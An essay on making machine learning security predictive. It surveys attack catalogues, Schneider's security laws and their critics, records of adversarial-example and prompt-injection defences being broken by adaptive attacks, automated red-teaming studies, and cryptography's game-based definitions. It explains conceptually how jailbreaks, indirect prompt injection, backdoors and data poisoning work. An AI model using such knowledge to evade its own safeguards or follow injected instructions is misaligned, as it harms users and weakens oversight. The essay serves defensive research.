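# Moving machine learning security from a catalogue of attacks toward a predictive theory

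## What it means for a security theory to predict

Machine learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data and how to defend those systems. A trained model depends on statistical patterns in its data, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions both altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into opposing lanes and stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

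MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks. ATLAS held 30 techniques in October 2021 (MITRE ATLAS release notes, 2021) and roughly 101 in May 2026 (*MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training firm CyberDefenders). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that new releases now come monthly. Theory has lagged behind, with few results that let anyone work out in advance which attack will succeed against which system, how often, or with what resources.

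Phishing, an older attack in which a deceptive message persuades somebody to let an attacker in, shows the difference between listing attacks and predicting them. A catalogue can record phishing only after people have fallen for it. A network designer who knew a theorem from the late 1990s could have predicted a limit on defences against it. A firewall is a kind of reference monitor, a component that checks each operation against a set of rules and blocks the ones that break them, and the theorem limits which rules any such component can enforce. The National Academies' *Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017) concludes from the theorem that a firewall may stop some phishing but cannot stop phishing as a class. This conclusion is less rigorous than the theorem. The report acknowledges that phishing has no precise definition, and its argument rests partly on the monitor being unable to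 understand natural language, which was a safer assumption in 2017 than it is now. The conclusion is still a prediction, because it applies to firewalls and messages that don't exist yet.

Indirect prompt injection, listed in NIST's index as NISTAML.015, closely resembles phishing. An attacker plants instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads the text follows them. A developer can learn from the index that the attack exists and can damage availability, integrity and privacy, but cannot work out from the entry whether it will succeed against a product that is about to ship.

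### Attacks, policies and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The altered stop sign is one. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse, so the attacker is normally the user. In prompt injection the user is the victim: the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" for a wider group of attacks, hence their word "indirect" for this one.)

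Attackers can also interfere before a model is deployed. Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST's example is a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier give whatever label the attacker picked. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, if they have access to the model, by altering it directly.

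These names don't indicate how strong the attacker is. A threat model defines this by describing what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) has far more options than one who can only query the model.

A policy states what a system must and must not do. A defence is any means of keeping the system to its policy while someone attacks it. An input counts as an attack only relative to a policy, so the same prompt can be a jailbreak of one company's model and an ordinary question to another's.

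### Laws about classes

*Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (Schneider, 2011) proposes laws that relate attacks, policies and defences, so that builders can predict the consequences of a design choice. Schneider argues that defenders have limited resources and build defences for the attacks they know about, so new kinds of attack tend to get through. A typical law would read, "Defenses in class D enforce policies in class P despite attacks from class A." Other laws would state which attacks a combination of two defences resists.

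For Schneider, predictive power makes such a statement a law. He thought it incidental that the laws of physics use continuous mathematics; laws about digital computers would probably use logic and discrete mathematics. In a later interview, IEEE's *Fred Schneider on Building a Body of Cybersecurity Laws* (2016), he compared the aim to bridge-building. Engineers calculate how thick the girders need to be before anyone drives across, whereas security designers mostly learn what their choices imply after somebody has attacked the finished system. Schneider partly blamed a research culture in which people find an attack, find a matching defence and write a paper. He thought they should go on to ask what class the defence belongs to and what every member of that class can and cannot do.

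Choosing the classes of attack is a large part of building a predictive theory. Attacks can be sorted by the interface they use, the information they require, the policy they violate, or how they fool the system's users. Some interfaces are easy to miss. For example, chilling a computer's memory chips helps an attacker recover encryption keys from them, so temperature is an input to the system.

Security specialists traditionally divide policies into confidentiality (who may learn what), integrity (what may change) and availability (when the system must respond). Schneider pointed out that these are not independent. A system that does nothing leaks no information, so anyone can achieve confidentiality by giving up availability. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks, so a claim about how well a model refuses means little without a statement of what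 the model must still answer.

Attackers keep inventing new attacks, so a law of this form may soon be irrelevant if its class A contains only known ones. Schneider answered this concern with an example, the Obfuscator Laws, which he had proved with Riccardo Pucella. An obfuscator uses a secret key to turn a program into a variant that does the same job with different internals, such as a different memory layout. Attacks often depend on those internals, so an attack written for the original will probably fail against the variant.

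To measure how good a defence this is, Pucella and Schneider compared two sets of attacks. The first contains every attack blocked by a given type system, which is a set of rules that stops a program from, say, treating a number as a memory address. The second contains every attack that would make a variant of the program abort under some key. Each law is a relation between the two sets. Nobody has to list the attacks in either set, so a newly invented attack does not make the law out of date.

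The forecast is relative, so a builder learns how obfuscation compares with type-checking but not how many attacks either will stop next year. Schneider conceded that even the comparison was incomplete. But the method answers the worry about unknown attacks, at least in principle, because a law can cover them by describing them in terms of what another defence would do to them.

### What a proof leaves open

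The most thorough objection came in 2017 from Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They argue that security researchers keep mixing deductive and inductive claims. A deductive claim, such as Pythagoras' theorem, follows with certainty from its axioms, and no observation can contradict it. An inductive claim, such as "all swans are white", generalises from observations, and one counterexample refutes it. A proof establishes something about a mathematical system, but attackers target real systems, and whether a real system satisfies the proof's assumptions is an empirical question. Herley and van Oorschot therefore dislike the phrase "provable security", because it applies a mathematical term to something people expect to keep them safe in the real world.

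One of their examples concerns SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers broke a variant of SSH that already had a security proof. The proof was correct, but its model of the protocol left out the different ways real implementations report errors. An attacker could extract small pieces of the protected text by watching those differences.

Schneider was a target of this criticism because he had proposed defining science by its predictive laws, which would let deductive results count as science. Herley and van Oorschot thought this blurred a distinction that other sciences had good reasons to keep. Their criticism is slightly unfair to Schneider, who wrote in the same paper that the axioms behind security laws may only approximate reality and that experiments are the way to check them. Herley and van Oorschot still thought proofs were useful, because a proof concentrates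 doubt on its assumptions. If a system's security depends on two or three stated assumptions, people know where to look when something goes wrong.

### Why insecurity is easier to observe than security

The second objection is that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system with no history of break-ins may not yet have faced an attack that would succeed. Herley (2016) worked out the consequences of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

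Let Y be the set of passwords that will never lead to a bad outcome. We can learn that a password is outside Y by seeing an attacker guess it, but we can never observe that a password is in Y, because that depends on everything that happens in the future. Let X be the set of passwords that obey some rule, such as having at least eight characters.

- "The rule is sufficient for security" means that X lies inside Y. One guessed password that obeyed the rule refutes it.
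- "The rule is necessary for security" means that Y lies inside X. To refute this, somebody would have to produce a member of Y that breaks the rule, and nobody can ever identify a member of Y.

So evidence can correct a claim that a set of countermeasures is sufficient, but not a claim that a countermeasure is necessary. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the claim that stronger passwords are necessary, since an attack could still come. As a result, a new attack is a reason to add a countermeasure, but no observation is a reason to drop one. Similarly, a successful attack will expose a designer's mistaken assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will expose a mistaken assumption that they can.

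A security claim can avoid Herley's objection, though, by naming a time interval. The claim that someone will guess a password can never be shown false, but adding "within a year" makes it testable. In machine learning, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that an attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts. That number serves the same purpose as Herley's interval. A forecast that some method will jailbreak a model on 5% of goals within 100 attempts can turn out too high or too low, whereas the claim that every safe chatbot needs an input filter can't be tested.

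Both objections draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being contradicted by observation. The idea still has defenders in security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), for example, proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, much as Popper described for science and Imre Lakatos for mathematics.

### Is security research already a science?

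The dispute about laws has run alongside one about experiments. In 2010 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether cyber-security could be put on a scientific footing. In *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010), JASON concluded that a science of cyber-security existed but was "underdeveloped in reporting experimental results". It found that researchers had no generally accepted way to describe an empirical study so that others could reproduce it, and that repeatability was not a central criterion for publication. JASON gave the highest priority to research protocols that would specify an experiment's initial conditions, the threats it allowed and the meaning of its security goals. It also called checking a system against known attack strategies "at best a backward-looking approach", and said that an attack nobody has observed cannot contribute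 to any metric.

JASON denied that cyber-security has intrinsic laws of nature like those in physics. Schneider, who had briefed the group, called for laws in a blueprint that appeared six months later. Their positions are closer than they may appear, since neither expected security to have constants of nature. JASON described the field as an applied science that draws on the mathematics of computation, and Schneider's own examples of laws are theorems about programs.

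Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, argued that the discussion of security as a science rested on an outdated picture of science. They considered five common complaints: that security experiments are impossible, that results cannot be reproduced, that there are no laws, that there is no common language, and that the work is just engineering. They answered most of these by showing that respected sciences have the same problems. For example, astrophysicists cannot create supernovae to study, and palaeontologists cannot rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs. They argued that a science needs structured observation, which includes case studies and field studies as well as controlled trials. "Reproducibility" also covers at least eight different things, from rerunning a test on the original materials to reaching a consistent result by another method, and few studies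 in any field achieve all of them.

Password research is their example of a literature that works this way. It draws on interviews, surveys, analyses of leaked passwords and controlled experiments. In one case, researchers tested a meter that rates a password's strength as the user types. People chose better passwords with the meter in the laboratory, but it had no discernible effect in a field trial on low-value accounts. Researchers ran both studies and so learned that a forecast of the field result based on the laboratory alone would have been wrong.

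Spring and colleagues also criticised Herley and van Oorschot for relying so heavily on Popper. They argued that refutation is straightforward when a claim is a precise logical sentence, but useful claims in biology and sociology rarely are, and that Popper's criterion doesn't help researchers design reliable observations. They recommended looking for mechanisms, meaning explanations of how a system's parts produce its behaviour, and using many kinds of evidence to constrain those explanations.

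Spring and colleagues make the stronger case that security research is a science, and their examples from astronomy and palaeontology are hard to refute. But a field can be a science and still predict badly, and the two sides disagree less about prediction than they seem to. Herley and van Oorschot list predictive power among the minimum properties of a scientific theory, and expect the range of things it predicts to grow over time. The National Academies wanted security science to predict when attacks are likely to succeed and to give evidence of cause and effect. A mechanism also has to support predictions, because researchers want one to know what will happen when somebody changes a part.

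### Four questions for a claimed law

Herley and van Oorschot borrow advice from the scientist John Platt that anyone who offers a hypothesis should name the observation that would refute it. This is hard to enforce. The organisers of one security workshop spent three years trying to get authors to state their hypotheses, with almost no effect, because insisting would have left the workshop without papers. Combined with Schneider's classes and the warnings about proofs, Platt's advice gives four questions to ask about any claimed law of machine learning security.

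1. Which classes of attacks, defences and policies does it relate?
2. What does it forecast before the experiment?
3. On what assumptions?
4. What observation would refute it?

Schneider discusses a result from the study of faulty computers that is a useful example. A component is replaced with 2t + 1 copies that all receive the same inputs, and the system takes the majority output. The defence is replication, the policy is that the output be correct, and the class of attacks is anything done to at most t of the copies. The prediction is that the majority will be right, since at least t + 1 copies are sound. The proof assumes that each copy's output depends only on its inputs. To rely on it in practice, an engineer must also assume that no more than t copies will go wrong together. That is reasonable for machines in separate buildings that fail by accident, but it is a poor assumption against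 an attacker, because the copies run the same code and share its flaws. An exploit that took over every copy would refute the claim that the system is safe without refuting the theorem.

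## Why attacks on machine learning accumulate faster than explanations

Much of what researchers know about defending machine learning models comes from watching defences fail, and the failures tend to follow the same steps. A team proposes a defence and tests it against existing attacks. Most of the attacks fail, so the paper reports a good score and a conference accepts it. Someone else then writes an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The defence fails, and another team tries a different idea. Each round leaves the field with one more attack, but nobody has to explain why the defence failed or which other defences would fail for the same reason.

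### The record from 2004 to 2025

The pattern is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting messages in attached images, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with lists of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added visual noise to confuse the software, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, because each side learns only from the other's last move. They urge designers to simulate attacks before releasing a system. They also complain that many researchers date the field from 2014, when adversarial examples for deep networks became widely known, and are rediscovering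 what earlier work had established.

By 2017 so many attempts to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples had failed that some researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against attacks that ignored them. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted it directly, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than without the detector.

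A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a shared reason for many failures. The usual attacks on image classifiers rely on the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. A defence can obfuscate the gradient, for example by adding randomness, so that these attacks fail and the model looks secure even though inputs that fool it still exist. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The stronger of the two still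 classified 47% of altered images correctly, and the claims made for it held up.

Designers of defences began to remedy this by running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Yet when they examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, they broke all thirteen, and most added no robustness at all. They needed no new techniques, so they blamed the way people ran the tests. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

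When researchers moved on to language models, much of this progress disappeared. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most people who proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little compute. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than practice with image classifiers a decade earlier. They attacked twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96%. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, it was 71%. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected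 set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario.

The four studies from 2017 to 2025 tested 44 defences and broke 42 of them at least partly. The first two came close to covering every defence of their kind at the time, so biased selection can't explain their results, though the 2020 and 2025 teams did choose their targets. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four, which suggests that few people were doing this work. Given this record, anyone who predicts that a skilled attacker will break a new defence that lacks a proof will usually be right. But that prediction doesn't include how much effort the attack will take. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. A company choosing between two defences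 would want to know both.

A few defences have held up. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still resists adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output, but the limit is typically so small that people would also fail to notice some larger changes. In the talk *Provably Secure Machine Learning*, Steinhardt (2017) listed three years of proposed defences and the attacks that broke them, and claimed that "1 proof = 3 years of research" because a proof ends the arms race, though only for a given threat model.

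### Why an attack is easier to publish

The asymmetry Herley described also affects what people can publish. Athalye and colleagues point out that one way past a defence is enough to show that it fails. A successful attack is therefore a finished result, which remains true of the system attacked and stays in the literature after everyone has abandoned that system. An explanation has to hold for cases nobody has tried yet, so it takes longer to support and is easier to overturn.

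Researchers can also publish an attack without stating which hypothesis it tests. Tramèr and colleagues complained that papers on broken defences typically describe only the final, successful attack, and leave out how the researchers found it and what else they tried. Readers learn that a defence is weak, but not which part the attackers suspected or which suspicions were wrong. For each of the thirteen defences they attacked, Tramèr and colleagues instead wrote down their initial guesses about why it might fail, tested them, and published the whole sequence. This shows that attack papers can provide something close to what Platt wanted from anyone who offers a hypothesis.

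Some of the failures may have come from vague rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that many papers never specified who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can learn to detect the attack well from samples, but if the defender moves first, the attacker can design around the detector. Gilmer and colleagues thought clearer rules might have avoided what they called a "cycle of falsification" over detectors. On this view, Carlini and Wagner refuted claims that the detectors' designers had never stated precisely. That is a fair criticism of the designers but a weak argument for the detectors, since real attackers usually can move second.

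Careers matter too, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022) collects talks from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Two speakers, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor, blamed "publish or perish" for research that favours quantity over quality. Another, Giovanni Apruzzese, argued that reviewers trust familiar benchmark datasets and are harsher on experiments that use anything else. Apruzzese described a paper that top security conferences rejected four times, each time partly because reviewers said it lacked details about its data, although the details were in the appendix.

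The seminar's organisers started from the premise that machine learning security had no comprehensive theory. Six years earlier, *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) had described a field split between several research communities with no common vocabulary, in which the science of defences was less developed than that of attacks. The number of published attacks had since grown a great deal.

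### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made the situation worse. The older problems were at least precisely defined. An attacker could change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. The field has not solved even this problem after a decade of work, and Rando and colleagues think the new problems are harder in three ways.

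Newer machine learning security problems are harder to define. Machine unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, originally had an exact goal. The resulting model should be indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular data point, and some methods achieve this. Developers of language models now want to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. A topic is spread over many documents and overlaps with knowledge the developer wants to keep, such as virology, so the old definition no longer applies and nobody has agreed on a new one.

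Jailbreaks are harder to solve than attacks on image classifiers. For image classifiers, software can search for the most damaging small change better than people can. A jailbreak is made of discrete words, can be any length, and aims at "harmful" output, which nobody can express as a formula for software to maximise. The best attacks that Rando and colleagues knew of came from human experts. A defender who can't search for the worst case automatically can't train against it or measure it. Certified defences don't help either, because they rely on a proof that assumes a stated limit on the attacker, and jailbreaks have no natural limit.

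Attacks on language models are also harder to evaluate. Harm has no mathematical definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack has worked. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Errors can also favour the defence. If a developer filters a model's output with something similar to the judge, the filter and the judge will tend to miss the same harmful outputs, and the defence can score almost perfectly without being effective. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand, which takes time.

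Rando and colleagues also present four opposing views. One is that research looks harder because it has finally turned to real security problems, and that the limit on pixel changes was only ever a toy. They accept that it was a toy, but reply that a field which can't make progress on carefully specified problems has little hope with vague ones. (They therefore want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on narrower, formal problems.)

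Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples, because a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to get every picture right. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to individually harmless questions. They also compare some newer defences, which look inside the model for signs of unwanted behaviour, to the detectors that failed in 2017.

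Some companies hope that layers of safeguards will make failures rare enough to tolerate. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders can't test them properly because they are complicated and secret. They mention earlier cases in computer security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

The last view, that progress is already happening, is probably the strongest. Newer models seem harder to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack other models succeeds up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress in the average case, while most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack. They are right that the worst case matters more as models become more dangerous. But the average is also useful for prediction, because a company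 that handles millions of requests can use it to estimate how many attacks will succeed.

### What breaking defences taught

Breaking defences did teach researchers how to test them. Adaptive testing became more common between 2017 and 2020, and designers became more willing to share code, which Tramèr and colleagues could get for all thirteen of their targets. The work also produced at least one explanation that can be used to predict failures. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues identified a class of defences that protect a model only by spoiling its gradients, and a class of attacks that gets around them. This is close to a law in Schneider's sense. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke two years later, had been designed to hide gradients, so a reader of the 2018 paper could have forecast its failure from that description alone.

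Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples when the standard attacks don't, but cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a defence could pass the checklist and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

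It is less clear how much of this expertise software can replace. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly does so by assembling an attack for each defence from reusable parts. It roughly matched or beat the best existing tool on 24 defences, and found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of them. This weakens the 2020 claim, though the parts came from attacks that people had already invented.

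Some designers of defences now pay for human attackers as well. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning untrusted text into an image before a model reads it. To test the idea, the researchers hired seven expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. The red-teamers submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That is about $50 per success, but some of those successes were against plain text, so the figure is not the cost of breaking the defence. Many academic groups could not afford this for every paper, which helps explain why fixed lists of old attacks remain popular.

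### What a longer list of attacks adds

Developers also run automated red-teaming tools against their models, keep every attack that works, and train the models to resist those attacks. In November 2026, the security journalist Mirko Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that, in a test of this practice, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence.

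In *PIPETTE*, the study behind the report, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small language models on 560 practice tasks. On one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and RL-Hammer 33%. The researchers then trained each model on the attacks each tool had collected, once by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and once by supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate recorded good behaviour. They tested the trained models with three attacks that were not in the training data. They did the same with a third tool, part of their own PIPETTE system, which earns an extra reward when it finds a new kind of attack. The table shows how many tasks out of 40 the most successful of the three attacks hijacked, converted from the percentages in the paper.

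| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B* | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| *Attacks collected on Llama-8B* | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

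PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but the evidence is thinner than that suggests. On Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size and the results differ by only one or two tasks. Only Qwen3-4B offers a real contrast in size, and there the larger collection produced a much weaker defence with one training method and a slightly stronger one with the other. Zorz also notes that He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates are not typical. The results show that adding thousands of attacks can fail to improve a defence, but they don't establish that extra attacks do harm.

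He et al. suspect that once a tool finds a trick that works, it will keep using it. Both older tools are rewarded for variety, but only in wording, which a tool can change while repeating the same trick. To test this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, condensed the descriptions into a short set of basic strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well that set explained attacks from a separate source. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, its score should rise as it collects more successful attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6.

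PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best defence in every setting, so size is clearly not harmful in itself. But it was also the most varied, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of size and variety. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of automated red-teaming, notes that measured variety grows with the number of attacks in a collection, and therefore compares collections at equal size. Training on equally large collections that differ in variety would test the explanation more directly. Automated tools also don't all have to be repetitive. *GPT-Red* reports strong diversity among its attacks, although it bases this on inspection rather than measurement.

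The tests of the finished PIPETTE system also show why a claim of adaptive testing needs detail. As He and colleagues point out, machine learning researchers usually call an attacker "adaptive" if it knows the defence, while security researchers mean that it keeps refining the attack based on the results. Attackers of the second kind succeeded against PIPETTE on at most 10% of tasks in about 250 attempts each, but they had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE and relied on a small model to write the attacks. In the same tests, they broke Meta SecAlign on at most 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken it 96% of the time. The attackers and the selection of tasks differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that PIPETTE has yet to face a strong attack. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect a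 model from an adaptive attacker. PIPETTE trains on a varied but fixed set, so their conclusion implies that a stronger attacker will break it.

Public collections of attacks may contain a similar amount of repetition. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions. Most are not successful attacks. In two competitions that contributed entries, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. After labelling several thousand records, Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks usually combine several techniques but draw on only a few mechanisms. They propose that six mechanisms cover the whole space of prompt injections, each tied to a property of how language models turn text into behaviour. They found that common benchmarks leave parts of this space untested,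 and that attackers in one competition favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks underrepresent.

A developer can use another thousand examples of a known mechanism to check that an old weakness has not returned. These examples are little help in predicting which attacks will come next, and because people and tools collect whatever works, the number collected of each kind doesn't show how common that kind will be. An attack that fits none of the six mechanisms would be more informative, because Damianakis and Psounis offer their list as a hypothesis that evidence can refute. They also plan to add classes as new exploits appear, so a proper test of the hypothesis will require someone to count how often new classes are needed.

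## How cryptography defined security and proved it

For centuries, cryptographers worked much like people who defend machine learning models do today. They designed ciphers to resist the known attacks, and people trusted each cipher until someone found an attack its designer had not considered. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that many systems had failed this way. He argued that a designer has to be sure that no method will break the cipher easily, including methods nobody has invented yet.

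A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee that a cipher is secure. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. But counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message cuts the number of plausible keys by a factor of about a trillion, and about 30 letters are usually enough to determine a single solution.

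### Perfect secrecy

Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy does not depend on how anyone attacks the cipher. He assumed that the attacker knows how the cipher works, has unlimited time and lacks only the key. Let P(M) be the probability that the attacker gives to a message M before intercepting anything, and P(M | E) the probability after intercepting the ciphertext E. A cipher has perfect secrecy if

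P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E.

Suppose the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", and the sender and receiver have privately agreed on one of two equally likely keys. One key turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and the other does the reverse. Someone who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about which message was sent.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are messages. Whatever ciphertext the attacker sees, every message must still be possible, so for each message there must be a key that encrypts it to that ciphertext. These keys must all be different, because if one key encrypted two messages to the same ciphertext, the receiver could not tell which one the sender meant. If the message can be any string of L bits, the key therefore needs at least L bits. The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy with a key of exactly L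 bits, by combining the message with a random key that is never reused.

This theorem covers all future methods of working out the message from the ciphertext, and it needs no assumption about the attacker's computer. But two people who want to exchange a terabyte in secret must first share a terabyte of key in secret. Shannon thought this was worth the trouble for the highest levels of military command, or when there are few possible messages. For other uses, he suggested building ciphers so that breaking one would require solving a problem "known to be laborious". He could not make this idea precise enough to prove theorems about it, and nobody did so for encryption until more than thirty years later.

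### A precise goal for practical encryption

By the early 1980s cryptographers had invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a matching secret key can decrypt it. The best-known system, RSA, uses a function that is easy to compute but apparently hard to reverse without the secret key. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that this isn't enough for secrecy, because a function that is hard to reverse for random numbers might be easy to reverse for English sentences. An attacker who can't recover a whole message might still recover part of it. Goldwasser and Micali were interested in playing poker over the telephone, where leaking even the colour of a card ruins the game. Another researcher had already found that an existing scheme leaked one bit per card.

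Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter *Symmetric Encryption* gives a similar example. An investor sends a broker a string of bits, one for each stock, with 1 meaning "buy". If the first bit leaks, an eavesdropper learns whether the investor is buying the first stock. If only the sum of the bits leaks, the eavesdropper still learns how many stocks the investor is buying.

Goldwasser and Micali therefore proposed a stronger goal, semantic security, which requires that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker could also have computed without it. This is Shannon's definition with a limit on the attacker's computing power. It also accounts for what the attacker already knows. If 90% of an investor's orders are to buy, an eavesdropper who always guesses "buy" will be right 90% of the time without intercepting anything. The encryption fails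 only if seeing the ciphertext lets the eavesdropper guess noticeably better than that.

Checking semantic security directly would mean considering every fact that someone might want to know about a message. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme is semantically secure if it meets a simpler requirement, that no efficient attacker can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart.

### The game

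Cryptographers now usually express the simpler requirement as a security game, a precise contest whose winning condition defines a breach. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) describes a game for shared-key encryption that tests for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack.

1. A referee picks a secret key at random and decides whether the game will take place in the "left" or the "right" world.
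2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. In the left world the referee returns an encryption of the first message, and in the right world an encryption of the second.
3. The attacker submits more pairs, choosing each one in light of the earlier replies, until they run out of time or queries.
4. The attacker outputs 1 to guess "right" or 0 to guess "left".

The attacker's advantage is

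Adv = Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the right world] − Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the left world].

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always correct has an advantage of 1. If the referee picks the world with a fair coin toss, an attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. An attack success rate has no such baseline, so a reader has to find out separately how often a trivial strategy would have succeeded.

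The game rules out every deterministic cipher, meaning one that always gives the same ciphertext for the same message and key. The attacker first submits the pair (A, A) and then the pair (A, B), where A and B are different messages. In the left world both replies are encryptions of A, so they match. In the right world the second reply is an encryption of B, which must differ from the encryption of A or the receiver could not tell the two messages apart. An attacker who outputs 1 whenever the replies differ has an advantage of 1 after two queries.

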